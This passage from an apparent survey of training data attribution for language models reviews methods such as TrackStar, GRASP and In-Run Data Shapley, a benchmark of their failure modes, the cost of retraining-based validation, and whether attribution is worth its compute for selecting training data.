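where $g_t$ is now the gradient of the loss. This resembles TracIn, except that the sum covers the steps in which the run actually used $z_i$. If a step is small enough for the examples' effects on the loss to add up, each example gets the same credit in every order, so the usual Shapley averaging over orders is unnecessary. A second-order version also accounts for interactions between examples in the same batch.

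The method runs during training and adds little compute if implemented efficiently. However, it measures the immediate effect of each step and ignores how later training strengthens or erases that effect. The original paper tested the scores by removing data with negative scores from a GPT-2 model's training set and retraining. The retrained model learned faster. As with DsDm, this result supports the ranking as a whole rather than the scores of individual documents.

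*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) introduced TrackStar, a system that searches training data for influential text, and applied it to an 8-billion-parameter model and more than 160 billion tokens of its pretraining data. TrackStar computes a gradient for each passage, adjusts it for the optimiser and the curvature of the loss, shortens it by random projection, and scales it to length 1. The scaling prevents passages with unusually large gradients from dominating every search. For each query, TrackStar compares the target's gradient with the stored ones.

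Chang and colleagues used two substitutes for the direct test, which would have been to retrain the 8-billion-parameter model without the retrieved passages. They checked whether the passages stated the fact in question, and BM25, a standard search method that matches words, did better than TrackStar on this check. They also trained the finished model for one more step on each retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. TrackStar did best on this measure.

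The extra training step measures a real effect, but that effect is nearly the same quantity that a gradient-based method calculates. The step does not show what would have happened if the passage had been missing from training at the point where it first appeared, perhaps a hundred thousand steps earlier. By the end of training, much of the passage's effect may have faded, as seems to have happened in Speck and Shepard's experiment.

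The *dattri-LLM* library computed scores for even larger models, with up to 110 billion parameters, on four H200 graphics processors. This benchmark measured speed on 512 sequences of 512 tokens each, or about 260,000 tokens. It shows that the calculation is possible for a model of that size, but provides no evidence about its accuracy.

### Changing one property of the data at a time

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) created a benchmark to find out why attribution fails, described in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value. Only the documents they wrote could have taught the model these facts, so a good method should rank those documents first. They could then vary one property of the data while keeping the others fixed.

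With one document per fact, TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, fewer than 10% of the right documents appeared in its top 50, and EK-FAC's success rate fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the test questions reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. Changing the number of facts had much less effect. BM25 did well throughout because the function names made the right documents easy to find.

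A method can score low here even when its influence estimates are correct, because leaving out any one of 50 redundant documents may have almost no effect. But redundancy would not explain why irrelevant documents ranked higher, or why EK-FAC missed 30% of the documents that were the only source of a fact.

Yu and colleagues found part of the explanation by scoring individual tokens. Only a few tokens in a document carried the relevant information, and averaging over the whole document diluted their scores. The standard loss also multiplies each token's gradient by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token. If the model has learned a fact well, $p$ is close to 1, so the tokens that state the fact have almost no gradient. In the three-example case above, dropping this factor changes the scores from 0.1, 0.25 and −0.25 to 1, 0.5 and −0.5, which ranks the confidently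 learned example first.

Dropping the factor and averaging only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points for the six methods to which both changes applied. This may be because the gradients come from a finished model. A token that no longer affects the weights may have greatly changed them earlier in training, when the model still gave it a low probability.

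The first of these changes also improved results in a retraining test on FTRACE-TREX, an existing collection of facts and documents that state them. Yu and colleagues removed the documents that each method ranked highest, retrained with eight seeds, and measured how much factual accuracy fell. A larger drop means the method found more influential documents. With the largest removals, the drop rose from 8% to 40% for TRAK and, with both changes, from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. Averaging only the top tokens made little difference on this dataset, so its benefit seems to depend on how concentrated the relevant information is.

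### Do the scores of single documents add up?

TRAK, MAGIC and TracIn all predict the effect of a group of documents by adding up individual scores. Min, Chen and Li (2026), in *GRASP*, argue that this is a basic flaw, because nearly identical documents are worth less together than the sum of their separate values. Their method subtracts a penalty for overlap:

$$\text{predicted value of } T=\sum_{i\in T}a_i-\lambda\,\Big\|\sum_{i\in T}v_i\Big\|^2$$

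Here $a_i$ is a score for document $i$ alone, $v_i$ is a short list of numbers that approximates how document $i$ would change the model, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If two documents both have $v_i=(1,0)$, the sum is $(2,0)$ and the penalty is $4\lambda$. If the second document has $v_i=(0,1)$ instead, the sum is $(1,1)$ and the penalty is only $2\lambda$.

The formula comes from a lower bound on the improvement from a single training step, so applying it to a whole run requires a further assumption. It also suits redundant documents better than documents that work only in combination. It predicts that two documents are worth more together than separately only if they push the model in partly opposite directions. The two documents that together teach a model that Paris is in Europe don't have to push in opposite directions.

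Min and colleagues tested their method on a 50-million-parameter language model with a pool of 10 billion tokens, and measured prediction accuracy on five sets of questions. Its average LDS was 0.361, compared with 0.174 for TracIn, 0.118 for TRAK and 0.051 for BM25. On one set, SciQ, they retrained on 30 subsets with three seeds each, and their method still led, with 0.414 against 0.235 for the best alternative.

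These scores alone don't show that interactions caused the improvement. GRASP also calculates the individual scores $a_i$ differently, using the network's last layer and reducing the effect of extreme values. Min and colleagues also set the size of the penalty using separate development tasks. A fair test would compare GRASP with and without the penalty.

The method took 0.27 days to prepare, compared with 2.2 days for TRAK or TracIn and 10 days for In-Run Data Shapley, and could then evaluate 100,000 subsets in five seconds. But an LDS of 0.361 leaves most of the variation in outcomes unexplained, even for a very small model.

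### The test itself needs retraining

Researchers have to retrain models to measure the accuracy of a method that avoids retraining. *TRAK* suggests that 100 to 500 models are enough to estimate the LDS. If a full run of the 8-billion-parameter model costs $1 million, 100 runs on half the data would cost $50 million, and 100 runs with 1% of the data removed would cost $99 million. Min and colleagues say they used a model with only 50 million parameters because of the cost of retraining.

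The evidence therefore comes mostly from small models or short fine-tuning runs, while the most important claims are about pretraining large models. Small and large models often respond similarly to a change in training data, but a method that accurately approximates this response for a small model may not do so for a large one, or when training is longer. Model size is not the main issue, since MAGIC was nearly perfect for a 2-billion-parameter model in fine-tuning but failed for an 86-million-parameter model trained from scratch.

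Comparing attribution methods with each other can't replace testing them against retraining. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models and five tasks. Rankings agreed moderately between methods that used the same kind of information, such as gradients or shared words, but little between methods that used different kinds. Methods of the same kind may agree only because they share assumptions, and when methods of different kinds disagree, the comparison doesn't show which is right.

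Some of the gap is due to budget, though. For the 1-billion-parameter model with 20 billion tokens, 100 runs on half the data would cost about $8,300, and 500 about $42,000. This model is more than ten times the size of the one in the GRASP experiments. Averaging several seeds for each subset would multiply the cost, but a well-funded laboratory could still afford it. The laboratory could also test predictions about the last part of training on a much larger model, by starting several runs from a late checkpoint and removing different data from each.

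### Is attribution worth its cost?

Developers who want to choose better training data need more from attribution than accuracy. Matlin and colleagues argue that it should have to beat selection methods that need less compute, such as text-quality classifiers and perplexity filters, when both have the same total budget. That budget must include the compute spent on discovering which data helps. If attribution uses as much compute as 30% of a pretraining run, the competing method should get 30% more training, or the same amount of compute to test different data mixtures.

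Under this rule, a ranking of documents gives little benefit for the computation it requires, because developers can use it only for the data it covers. Matlin and colleagues want to use attribution instead to find properties that make text useful. Developers could then select new documents with those properties without computing more gradients, and reuse the initial computation for several models.

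A 2025 study by Coalson and colleagues used influence functions to find the sources of toxic language in a 160-million-parameter model. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model's perplexity 21% worse. They then found that the harmful influence was concentrated in small clusters of tokens. Penalising about 2% of tokens during training reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. Penalising the same tokens also worked for models with up to 1 billion parameters.

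Matlin and colleagues note that all the models trained on the same text, so the study did not test whether the pattern would help identify harmful tokens in a new collection. They also note that the study did not compare the method with a low-compute toxicity classifier, taking into account the compute needed for the influence calculations.

They offer no new experiments, and they accept that simpler selection methods may be good enough for many decisions. They say they would be proved wrong if selection rules from attribution failed to beat classifiers or perplexity filters on new data at equal total compute. A single failure would be hard to interpret, because either the supposed property of the data or the influence estimate behind it could be wrong. To tell which, they recommend checking the estimates by retraining small models.
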